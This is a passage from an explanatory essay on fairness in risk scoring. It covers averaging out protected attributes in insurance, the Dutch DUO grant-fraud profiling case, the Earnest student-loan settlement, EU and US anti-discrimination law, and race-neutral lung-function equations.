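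*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with sensitive attributes that are deliberately recorded with errors to protect privacy. In the example of the invented lender, every applicant might enter their group into a device that reports the correct group 75% of the time and the wrong one 25% of the time. The lender never learns any individual's group. Outside the district, applicants recorded as group 1 would default 13.0% of the time and the others 10.7% of the time. The lender knows the device's error rate, so it can calculate that about 60% of the applicants recorded as group 1 and 14% of the others really belong to group 1. Dividing the 2.3-point difference in default rates by 0.46, the difference between those two shares, gives the true direct effect of 5 points. The lender needs more data to estimate this effect as precisely as it could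 with accurate records.

### Making premiums cover the claims

An insurer that averages out an attribute may collect too little or too much in premiums. If the effects are additive, the mean of the lender's averaged predictions equals the true default rate of 0.165. But if belonging to group 1 adds 0.05 to the risk outside the district and 0.10 inside it, the true default rate is 0.18, while the averaged predictions are 0.125 outside the district and 0.25 inside it, with a mean of 0.175. The lender would underestimate its losses by half a default per 100 loans, because averaging ignores the concentration of group 1 in the district, where its extra risk is higher.

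The lender could add 0.005 to every prediction or, as the multi-task paper mentions, change the weights. Giving group 1 a weight of 4/7 instead of 1/2 raises the predictions to about 0.129 and 0.257, and the mean to 0.18. Either correction treats the groups alike, but 4/7 is not group 1's actual share, so the lender would have to explain why it sets prices for a population that does not exist. The equal weights of Arévalo and Oliva have a similar problem wherever the groups differ in size, as they did at the German insurer.

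The totals can also go wrong because customers respond to the new prices. If low-risk people pay more than their claims cost, some may cancel their policies, which leaves the insurer with riskier customers and forces it to raise premiums again. Economists disagree about how common this is. It should matter less for car liability cover, which is compulsory, than for life insurance, which is optional. Aseervatham and colleagues cite estimates by the consultancy Oxera that unisex car premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands were higher than the weighted average of the earlier prices for men and women. The difference could reflect the cost of changing the pricing system, or insurers' uncertainty about who their customers would be.

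### Should the mediated effects stay?

Full PA-neutrality would also remove the effects that sex has through engine power and mileage. In the German data, men's cars had on average 15 kilowatts more power than women's. At about €0.30 per kilowatt, this adds less than €5 a year to men's average premium. Supporters of averaging can say that the charge is for the engine, and that a woman who buys the same car pays it too. The charge also gives drivers a reason to choose a less powerful car, and if the insurer waived it for men, other customers would have to pay for the damage.

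Full neutrality would conflict with Test-Achats. To work out which car a man would have driven if his sex had had no effect, the insurer needs to know that he is a man, and it would then charge him less than a woman with the same car. The ruling forbids this kind of difference in individual premiums. An EU insurer therefore has to stop at averaging, or find a way to remove mediated effects that does not depend on the applicant's sex.

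*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) defends this limit with an example in which the permitted factors contain all the relevant information and the protected attribute adds nothing. The resulting price is free of proxy discrimination but fails all three of the most common tests of fairness between groups. Similarly, if the direct effect were zero, the lender's predictions would be 0.10 and 0.20 whichever group an applicant belonged to, but the group averages would still be 0.16 and 0.12. The example does not settle the dispute, because people who find such a price acceptable will see a reason to distrust the group tests, while people who think that members of group 1 should not have ended up in the district will see a reason to distrust the price.

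The case against stopping at averaging is stronger for the district than for engines. If landlords elsewhere turned away members of group 1, charging them for living in the district penalizes them a second time for that discrimination. Averaging treats the district and the engine the same because it depends only on whether a factor affects the risk, not on how people came to have it. The Commission's test of a true risk factor has the same limitation.

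The amount that averaging removes also depends on what the insurer records. In the earlier example, recording schooling turned 0.03 of the lender's direct effect into a mediated one, which would widen the gap after averaging from 0.04 to 0.07. A firm could therefore widen the gap lawfully by collecting more mediators. It could defend this by saying that the new data let it identify well-educated members of group 1 and charge them less. This would benefit those members but not the group as a whole.

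Averaging therefore seems a sensible minimum, since hardly anyone defends a proxy effect, but not a full definition of neutrality. Someone still has to judge whether each mediator's effect should remain, as with department choice at Berkeley. Keeping the effects of mileage and engine power looks right, because drivers can largely choose them and others bear the cost of accidents. For the district, the lender could average out residence as well as group membership. It would then predict 0.165 for everyone, without asking a new applicant's group. If it had recorded age or income, those factors would keep only their own weights and would not stand in for the district. Residents from both groups would benefit, including group 0, at the expense of applicants from elsewhere.

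## Student grants and student loans

An organisation can leave ethnicity out of its calculations and still rely on facts that ethnicity has influenced. DUO, the Dutch government agency for student finance, chose students for fraud checks by their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. The government later apologised for the checks and paid compensation. Earnest, an American lender, scored people who wanted to refinance their student loans partly by how often former students of their college had defaulted. It paid $2.5 million in a settlement but denies breaking the law.

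### How DUO chose whom to check

Dutch students who live away from their parents can claim a larger grant than those who live at home, by some €200 a month according to DutchNews.nl (2024). A student who registers at a friend's address but still lives with their parents gets the extra money unlawfully. From 2012 to 2023 DUO looked for such cases with a points formula, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, print in full:

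risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2), 1.1 for the higher vocational levels (MBO 3-4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points for distance and age range from 120 for a teenager with the same postcode as their parents to 5 for someone over 25 who lives more than 50 km away. The adjustment adds at most 30 points, depending on how long the student has lived away from home and whether the ages in different records match. The table gives the scores of 21-year-olds without an adjustment.

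| Distance from parents | Points | Score, MBO 1-2 | Score, university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km, different postcode | 85 | 102 | 68 |
| 2 to 5 km | 65 | 78 | 52 |
| 10 to 20 km | 30 | 36 | 24 |
| More than 50 km | 15 | 18 | 12 |

DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. The vocational student living 3 km from home is therefore high-risk, while the university student at the same distance is not. Students whose parents had no known address scored 0, and DUO recorded their risk as "unknown".

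Staff picked students for home visits by hand, working down regional lists in order of score, so a high score did not automatically lead to a visit. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a follow-up report by a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms, describes their instructions. Staff left out student houses and care institutions. They considered how many people lived at an address relative to its size, whether the student was registered with relatives and, again, how far away the parents lived.

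### Measuring the effect without data on origin

DUO did not record where students or their parents came from. Suspicion of bias arose because lawyers told journalists in 2023 that 367 of the 376 students they had defended against DUO had a migration background. The education ministry then hired the accountancy firm PwC to investigate, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, whose *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing prejudice") repeats the lawyers' figure.

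PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) relied on migration statistics for postcodes. According to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* (2024), the ministry admitted that students were more likely to get a visit if they lived in neighbourhoods with many migrants or had surnames that did not sound traditionally Dutch. Neighbourhood and surname are both rough measures of origin. Many people of Dutch origin, for example, live in neighbourhoods with many migrants. PwC concluded only that it could not be certain DUO had treated equal cases equally.

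In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied the missing figures, but only as counts for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's addendum traces the 2014 students through each stage. A non-European migration background means the student, or at least one parent, was born outside Europe.

| Students in 2014 | Number | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
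| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Picked and visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

These students were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high score, 6.2 times as likely to be picked, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

The formula contributed to this gap through education and distance. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of students at MBO 1-2 and 13.2% of those at university. They also made up more than 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents, but only 11.1% of those living more than 50 km away. They were older on average, which worked in their favour because older students got fewer points.

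Manual selection by staff contributed more to the disparity than the formula did. In the very-high-risk category, with scores of 80 and above, 43.5% of students had a non-European background. If staff had picked at random from that category, students with a non-European background would have been about 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to get a visit, but they were actually about 6.1 times as likely. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials and did not investigate where the extra disparity came from. The selection instructions probably explain some of it, because they included distance from the parents' home, which was already part of the formula. Students with the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but Algorithm Audit calculates that they were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit.

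In 2019 the formula looked harmless on the same measure, the overall rate of high scores. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high score. This is because many refugees and other migrants scored 0, as the Dutch state does not know their parents' address. Among students with a known distance, those with a non-European background were about 1.4 times as likely as everyone else to score as high risk, and staff picked them 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

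Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on students' origin. Their tool repeatedly splits the students into smaller clusters, looking for groups with very different rates of high scores. For 2014 it found three clusters, in which 50%, 19% and 3% of students were high-risk. They then estimated the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster, which was 41%, 17% and 10%. The tool sorted students by the same three facts that DUO used to calculate the score, so differences in score between the clusters were to be expected. An auditor can use the tool to choose which students to look at, but the data linking the clusters to migration still came from the statistics office.

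### Whether DUO found more misuse or only looked harder

Algorithm Audit attributes the 86.3% in the last row of the table largely to excessive checking. Visiting a group more often raises the number of cases found, but doesn't by itself raise the share of visits that find misuse. According to the counts in the table, about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, against about 17% of visits to other students. If staff had simply been too quick to visit students with a non-European background, one would expect those visits to find misuse less often than visits to other students.

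The difference has several possible explanations. Among the students staff picked, misuse may have been more common in this group. Staff may have had better evidence before visiting them, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly during the visits, a possibility Algorithm Audit could not examine. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four court cases, so some findings were wrong. But formal objections to DUO succeeded equally often regardless of the student's origin, which gives no sign that findings against this group were less reliable.

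Random checks could settle the question, but DUO made too few. It checked 387 randomly chosen students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases. That is about 25 cases of misuse in total, too few to compare by origin.

The random checks gave the formula little support. Algorithm Audit found no significant link between age and misuse, and a link with education in 2014 but not in 2017. Only distance had some consistent support. The targeted process as a whole found misuse far more often than chance, in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, but it also included the staff's paper research and their choice of whom to visit, so its success is no evidence that vocational students should have had a higher factor. The Dutch Ministry of Education conceded in a memo that the system had no scientific basis and that nobody had maintained it properly.

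### Apology and compensation

The Dutch Ministry of Education told parliament that the minister stopped the targeted checks in June 2023 and that DUO has since chosen students at random. On 1 March 2024 the minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority later reached a similar conclusion about the years 2013 to 2022, when DUO checked about 21,500 students. According to DataGuidance, the authority found that the risk factors had no objective justification and that DUO therefore had no valid legal basis for processing the students' data.

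On 29 October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory selection process is invalid. Two weeks later the minister announced €61 million for more than 10,000 students, an average of at most roughly €6,000 each, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. DUO had fined students and demanded that they repay grants. In a later letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Education (2026) also accepted that the state is liable for damage the unlawful checks caused.

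The court's reasoning concerns how DUO selected students, not whether they had lived where they claimed. It therefore seems to protect students who had misused the grant, including those of Dutch origin. This often happens when courts exclude evidence, but it differs from PA-neutrality, which would correct only the effects of a student's background.

### What each policy would have changed at DUO

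In a causal graph of DUO's process, arrows run from migration background to type of education, distance and age, and from each of these to the score, but not directly from background to the score. There may be a direct arrow from background to the home visit, since the staff who picked students could presumably see their names.

Deleting students' origin from the formula would have changed nothing, because the formula did not contain it. DUO also could not have averaged origin out, the way an insurer can with sex, because that method corrects weights that a model has learned from data, and people at DUO had chosen these weights by hand. To use the method, the agency would first have had to fit a new model to a large random sample of students whose origin it knew.

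Suppose such a model had shown that education does not predict misuse once distance is known. Every student would get the same education factor, say 1.0, and both 21-year-olds living 3 km from home would score 65. Most of this improvement would come from using evidence, and little from the averaging. The gap that arises through distance would remain.

Full neutrality would adjust the distance as well. A 21-year-old whose parents came from Morocco might live 800 metres from them. If students of Dutch origin at the same rank live 15 km away, her points would fall from 85 to 30. DUO would then hardly ever visit her, but would still visit a neighbour of Dutch origin who lives equally close to his parents. With the Dutch-origin rate as the standard, DUO would have picked about 290 students with a non-European background in 2014 instead of about 1,780. Those 1,780 visits led to some 1,070 findings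 of misuse, so if the findings were sound, most of these cases would have gone undetected.

Here, at least, the right party would bear the cost. A private lender can object that it should not pay for past injustice, but DUO is part of the state, and an undetected case costs the treasury a few hundred euros a month. It is harder to answer the neighbour who has the same address and living arrangements as a student who is not visited, but gets a visit because of where his parents were born.

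Random selection avoids his complaint. It gives everyone the same chance of a visit without any data on origin, and it removes the effect of background along every path, at least until the visit begins. A lottery is much easier to defend for fraud checks than for college places, where it looked absurd because it ignored how well applicants would do. A visit is a burden that honest students can share.

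At the 2014 rate, however, DUO has to check about 28 random students to find one case, compared with fewer than three under the old process. Finding the same 1,240 cases would take about 34,000 checks a year, nearly all of them on honest students. A compromise that needs fewer checks would be to divide students into high and low risk by distance alone, which has some support in the random samples, and stop staff from counting distance again when they choose whom to check.

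The choice also matters to people outside the protected group. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that DUO's profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as by race. A vocational student of Dutch origin had the same factor of 1.2 as her classmates from migrant families. She would keep that factor under neutrality about ethnicity, but not under a random draw or a formula that leaves out education.

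### Earnest and the default rate of a college

Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015. Its model was a scorecard, for which staff chose the variables and weights they expected to predict default. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. Until 13 September 2017, the score included the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans.

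The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced the settlement in July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement itself, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that the default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected approvals and loan terms. It does not give the size of the difference.

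The attorney general made several other allegations. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model without a written policy on when to do so, and they discussed one another's biases in chat messages. Earnest then built its model for new student loans partly to replicate earlier decisions. The model could therefore have learned the underwriters' habits, like the model trained on the decisions of the clerk who set interest rates by race. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens and had no green card. It never tested its models for unequal effects.

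Rejected applicants were unlikely to discover any of this. Lenders must tell them the specific reasons for a refusal, but staff chose the reasons from a menu that at times lacked the educational variables. An applicant rejected because of her college might therefore have received a letter giving a different reason.

Race affects the score mainly through the college a person attends. It influences the choice of college, for example through family wealth and schooling, and the college's default rate then affects the score. That rate depends on the incomes and family wealth of the applicant's former classmates, so it also includes the effects of race on them. Two nurses with equal salaries and debts could get different offers because one had poorer classmates.

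Part of the path may be relevant to repayment. A college that teaches well can raise its graduates' earnings, and a low default rate may reflect this. But people who refinance have usually left college and started work, so a lender can look at their actual income and payments. The college's average should add less information about them than about an 18-year-old.

As with DUO, there was no protected attribute to delete. If "attended a college with a high default rate" replaces "lives in the poorly served district", the three policies rank as they did for the invented lender, and only full neutrality closes the gap between the groups. Nobody had derived Earnest's weights from repayment records, so Earnest may have done better or worse than the invented lender did with deletion. The published allegations don't compare each college's penalty with how often its graduates failed to repay Earnest.

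Earnest would have needed data on race to apply averaging or full neutrality. As a student lender, it generally could not ask applicants their race, but it could have estimated it from surnames and addresses, with some error. Under full neutrality, it would then have replaced a Black applicant's college default rate with the rate at the same rank among white applicants.

The settlement instead bans both the Cohort Default Rate and a college's rank from all of Earnest's models. This resembles the lender's option of averaging out the district as well as the group. White graduates of colleges with high default rates benefit too, and graduates of colleges with low rates lose an advantage, whatever their race. The ban does not cover other facts that could play the same role, such as the type of degree. The settlement relies on testing every model at least once a year to address these, but sets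 no limit on how large a difference between groups may be.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

Bothmann and colleagues move from a norm against using a protected attribute to a norm against using its consequences. Legal rules are more limited than the second norm and in some respects conflict with full neutrality, even though DUO and Earnest both got into trouble over formulas that did not use ethnicity.

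EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people with the attribute at a particular disadvantage. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice found that Spanish pension rules discriminated indirectly against women because they disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women.

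An organisation can defend a practice of this second kind by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Protecting public money is a legitimate aim for DUO. But the random checks gave poor support for using education and age, so these criteria were hardly appropriate. Using distance might have been appropriate. To show that it was also necessary, DUO would have had to consider less harmful methods, and Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had examined which groups its formula affected.

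The defence means that EU law does not require an organisation to remove every path. If distance predicted misuse well and nothing less harmful worked as well, DUO could lawfully use distance, even though students from migrant families more often live near their parents. Full PA-neutrality would still remove the part of that difference that migration background caused.

In another way, the law covers more than PA-neutrality does. The Spanish case depended on how many part-time workers were women, and nobody had to prove that being a woman had caused them to work part-time. A claimant can therefore succeed without a causal graph, and can succeed even if a confounder explains part of the difference.

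The remedies differ as well. An organisation that loses such a case normally has to drop or change the practice for everyone, as DUO did. If DUO had lowered the scores of students from migrant families, two students with identical records would have had different scores because of their origin. This looks like direct discrimination against the student without a migrant background. Insurers who want to remove the mediated effects of sex face the same obstacle under Test-Achats. EU law lets states compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnicity, but a corrected fraud score would be an unusual way to do so.

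Data protection law also creates a practical obstacle by limiting the recording of ethnicity. According to Holstege and colleagues, the EU's AI Act may permit an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but lawyers are still unsure how the two laws interact. An agency that wants only to measure its effect on ethnic groups can ask a statistics office for group totals, as DUO did.

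### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

American lawyers make a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a practice that is neutral on its face, such as the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. Under the lending rules in force until 2026, a lender could defend such a practice if it met a legitimate business need and no method with a less unequal effect could meet that need.

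*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) explains the defence with a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both predict default only because they reveal who is divorced. If the bank can predict default equally well from something unrelated to marriage, such as military service, it must use that less unequal method. Fagan proposes basing the legal test on such comparisons. If two models are equally accurate, the law would require the one whose variables reveal less about protected attributes. If their accuracy differs slightly, he suggests that lawmakers cap how much the variables may reveal.

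Earnest would have to drop the college's default rate if income, debts and payment history predict default as well without it. Otherwise, the company could have defended using it, and the effect of race on the interest rate through college would have been lawful. The parties settled without a trial, so the question of whether the default rate was needed remains open.

Fagan would leave plaintiffs to find the better model, provided they can get data for testing. This seems optimistic for someone like a rejected applicant at Earnest, who might not even have known that her college affected the decision.

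### The federal rollback

Disparate impact has lost much of its federal support since then. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, followed with a rule published on 22 April 2026. The rule removed the 1977 "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

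The act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. The CFPB now holds that these words do not refer to the effects of a lender's actions, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Consumer Law Center objects that Congress, the courts and earlier regulators had taken the opposite view for 50 years.

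The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, but the rule does not bind courts to the bureau's reading of the act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with that reading. When the bureau published the rule, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that state attorneys general or consumer groups would sue and that the litigation could take years.

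Other federal laws are harder for agencies to change. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. An agency can stop bringing such cases, but it can't repeal a statute or overrule the Court, and private plaintiffs can still sue. KPMG notes that the CFPB's rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged. A mortgage lender may therefore still be liable for unequal effects that a student lender could defend under the CFPB's new reading.

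State law also limits the effect of the change on lenders like Earnest. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate broke the federal credit act and was an unfair practice under the state's own consumer protection law. The new rule weakens the first kind of claim in future cases, but not the second. American Banker lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules, so a national lender may still have to test its models for disparate impact. In other states, the law now gives lenders less reason to remove even proxy effects, and doesn't require them to remove every effect of race.

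### Whether correcting for race is lawful

Removing these effects anyway may conflict with the ban on disparate treatment. In *SFFA v. Harvard*, the 2023 ruling on college admissions, the Supreme Court objected that the programmes lacked measurable objectives and a meaningful end point, used race against some applicants and relied on stereotypes. It also warned colleges against doing indirectly what they may not do directly.

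PA-neutrality answers some of these objections better than ordinary affirmative action does. Its objective is measurable, at least in principle, and the correction ends when the attribute no longer has any effect. But it still uses race against some applicants whenever places are limited. It also estimates the effect of race from group averages, so Black applicants with the same test score would get the same correction whether their families were rich or poor, unless the model also accounted for wealth. The Court's exception for how race has affected an applicant's life concerns that individual's experiences, such as discrimination she had to overcome, so a college that raised every Black applicant's score by a formula would probably break the law.

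The ruling concerned colleges and does not directly govern private lenders, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them from discriminating by race. If Earnest had adjusted the college default rate for Black applicants only, two people with the same record would have been charged different interest rates because of their race. Special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups used to offer a way around this. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the CFPB's 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics in these programmes. This appears to rule out the most obvious option for a company.

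Averaging race out is easier to defend, but legal scholars disagree about whether using race to estimate a model's weights counts as disparate treatment. Of those Fagan cites, Pauline Kim argues that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and need no special justification. Jason Bent thinks that methods that consider race need the same justification as affirmative action. Sandra Mayson warns that using race in a model may itself be intentional discrimination. All three wrote before the 2023 ruling, which did not decide the question but makes Kim's position riskier to rely on.

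Dropping a variable for everyone is the safest choice. A lender that removes college default rates because they add nothing to its predictions treats all applicants alike and has a reason unrelated to race. If the rates do improve its predictions and the lender drops them only to approve more Black applicants, an opponent could cite the Court's warning about indirect methods. Fagan reports that challengers have begun to make this argument against schools that pursue diversity through neutral criteria. He thinks universities can still recruit by family income or by whether an applicant's parents went to college, even though both correlate with race.

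## Lung-function tests without race

Medical societies have also begun to drop race from their formulas. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, report that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight algorithms that have dropped their race adjustment since 2020. A low predicted risk helps a defendant or a borrower, but it can leave a patient's illness untreated. Spirometry, a common breathing test, shows the effects of removing race from a formula that helps decide who gets treatment.

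### One patient and two equations

In spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows out as hard as possible into a machine that measures the forced vital capacity (FVC), which is all the air the patient can blow out, and the FEV1, the amount blown out in the first second. Tall people have larger lungs, so doctors compare each result with the value that a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For years, the recommended equations also used race. A result counts as abnormal if it is below the lower limit of normal, the level that 5% of the healthy reference group fall below.

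In *ATS Statement on the Use of Race and Ethnicity*, Lovinsky-Desir gives the example of a 47-year-old woman, 165 cm tall, with an FEV1 of 2.0 litres. The table compares her result with two of the equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research network, published in 2012.

| | Equation for Black patients | Equation for White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted FEV1 | 2.53 L | 2.94 L |
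| Lower limit of normal | 1.93 L | 2.31 L |
| Her FEV1 as a share of the prediction | 79% | 68% |
| Standard deviations from the prediction (z-score) | −1.46 | −2.43 |
| Result | Normal | Abnormal |

About 7% of healthy Black women of her age and height have a lower FEV1 than she does, but fewer than 1% of comparable White women do. A laboratory using these equations would therefore have called her lungs normal if she was Black and abnormal if she was White.

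### Why laboratories compared patients with their own race

*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), an official statement of the American Thoracic Society, describes the history of adjusting lung-function results for race. In the 19th century Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery doctor, built a spirometer and claimed that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. In 1974 Rossiter and Weill studied asbestos workers in Louisiana and proposed a correction of 13.2%. They argued that Black and White workers lived and worked in similar conditions, and that genetics was therefore the main explanation for the difference.

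Race adjustment was also used to protect workers. In 1978 the US cotton dust standard proposed a 15% adjustment for Black workers so that employers would not turn them away because of a breathing test.

Black Americans' lung function is 12% to 15% lower than White Americans' after adjustment for age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. One common explanation was that leg length and chest size differ by race among people of the same height. But poverty and pollution also impair lung growth. Bhakta and colleagues cite reviews of studies in White populations that suggest social disadvantage lowers FEV1 by about 0.4 litres in children and young adults. That is as large as the gap between the two predictions for the 47-year-old.

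The reference groups left out smokers and people with known lung disease, but not people who had grown up in poverty or breathed polluted air. If many apparently healthy Black people have lost some lung capacity for these reasons, an equation based on them makes the loss look normal. Nobody knows how much of the racial gap these causes explain. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which estimates of their share of the gap in FEV1 ranged from 2% to 43%.

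In 2023 the society recommended a single equation for everyone, which 30 of the 33 participants in its workshop supported. One of the three who disagreed believed that ancestral climates had produced inherited differences in body proportions, and another worried about losing precision. Not every laboratory has followed the advice. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a US survey, 54% of respondents said their laboratory used a race-neutral equation and 30% said it used a race-specific one.

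### How the race-neutral equation works

The recommended equation, GLI Global, averages over race, much as an insurer can average over sex. It uses the same data as the 2012 equations, from about 74,000 people, but weights the data so that the White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian groups count equally. Lovinsky-Desir calls it "race-neutral in application, not in construction".

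Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* that GLI Global gives each group one weight for all ages, although the mix of groups varies with age. White people, who have the largest predicted volumes, therefore have more influence on the predictions for the oldest adults. For women of average height over 78, GLI Global predicts a higher FVC than the 2012 equations do for any of the four groups, so healthy old women may appear to have a lung problem. Age has become a partial proxy for race, as it did for sex in the German study of car insurance. Graham and colleagues prefer a simple average of the 2012 predictions for the four groups, which avoids this problem.

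Any average also implies an assumption about what causes the gap. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that GLI Global treats Black adults as if harmful social and environmental conditions caused 62% of the Black–White gap in FEV1. Moving the 47-year-old's prediction 62% of the way from 2.53 to 2.94 litres gives about 2.78, so her FEV1 would be 72% of the prediction. The 62% follows from giving the four groups equal weight, not from evidence. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite an estimate of 26%, which would put her at 76%. The true share could be higher than 26%, because measures such as income and education capture only part of the conditions people grow up in.

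### Who is newly classed as impaired

Diao and colleagues (2024) calculated what would happen if the United States replaced the 2012 equations with GLI Global. They used data on 369,077 people from five sources, including national health surveys, the UK Biobank and records of people waiting for lung transplants. They applied both sets of equations to the same measurements and used a representative survey to project the results to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can complete the test properly.

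About 12.5 million people would get a different classification of lung impairment. The largest changes are in nonobstructive impairment, in which the lungs hold or release too little air although the airways are not blocked. Findings of this impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Such a finding often leads to further tests, for example for diseases that restrict the lungs. The table also shows projections for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, and for jobs and disability payments.

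| Projected change | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People with nonobstructive impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| People with moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| People ineligible for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The firefighting figures cover adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom are presumably not seeking firefighting jobs. Payments to Black veterans would rise by about 17%, and payments to White veterans would fall by about 1%. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

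Diao and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend surgery to remove lung cancer for Black patients. Some of these patients might miss a cure, while others might avoid an operation that their lungs could not withstand.

### Which equation predicts illness better

The change gives Black patients who newly count as impaired a chance of treatment if they have undiagnosed disease, but needless tests and worry if they are healthy. Diao and colleagues tried to find out which is the case by comparing how well the equations predict symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and death. The differences in AUC, the measure of accuracy in the Wisconsin mortgage test, were tiny, at most 0.011. At the usual cut-off, however, for most of these outcomes, GLI Global correctly flagged more Black people who had or developed the problem, but also wrongly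 flagged more who did not.

Other studies also found no advantage in using race. In *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) found none for breathlessness or for signs of disease on chest scans. Bhakta and colleagues report that Black and White people with the same score have more similar death rates when the score comes from a single equation for both groups. They concede this could be a coincidence, because lung disease explains little of the difference in death rates between Black and White Americans.

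Predicting death well is weak evidence that an equation separates healthy lungs from diseased ones. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested an obviously bad equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. Its AUC for death within ten years was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI Global and 0.604 for the race-specific equations. It probably does well because old people have a lower FEV1 and are more likely to die, even if nothing is wrong with their lungs. The studies give good reason to think that dropping race loses little accuracy, but they don't show how many of the new findings are real disease.

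### The same operation as warping

None of these medical studies discusses warping, but a race-specific equation ranks patients within their own group, as rank-preserving warping does with defendants. The 47-year-old is at about the 7th percentile of healthy Black women. A woman at the same percentile of healthy White women would have an FEV1 of about 2.4 litres. If a laboratory warped the patient's 2.0 litres to 2.4 and then applied the equation for White patients, she would be above its limit of 2.31 and count as normal, as she does under the equation for Black patients.

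Warping removed eight prior offences from the calculation for the 63-year-old defendant in Florida, which lowered his predicted risk and could spare him time in jail. The same method could leave the patient undiagnosed, because it adds 0.4 litres to her actual breath volume.

In *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, 9.3% of Black people and 8.5% of White people had an abnormally low FEV1 when each group had its own equation. With an average equation, the figures were 21.3% and 5.1%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that race-specific scores are independent of race and that scores from GLI Global are not. So GLI Global, which doctors call race-neutral, is further from PA-neutrality than the race-specific equations it replaced.

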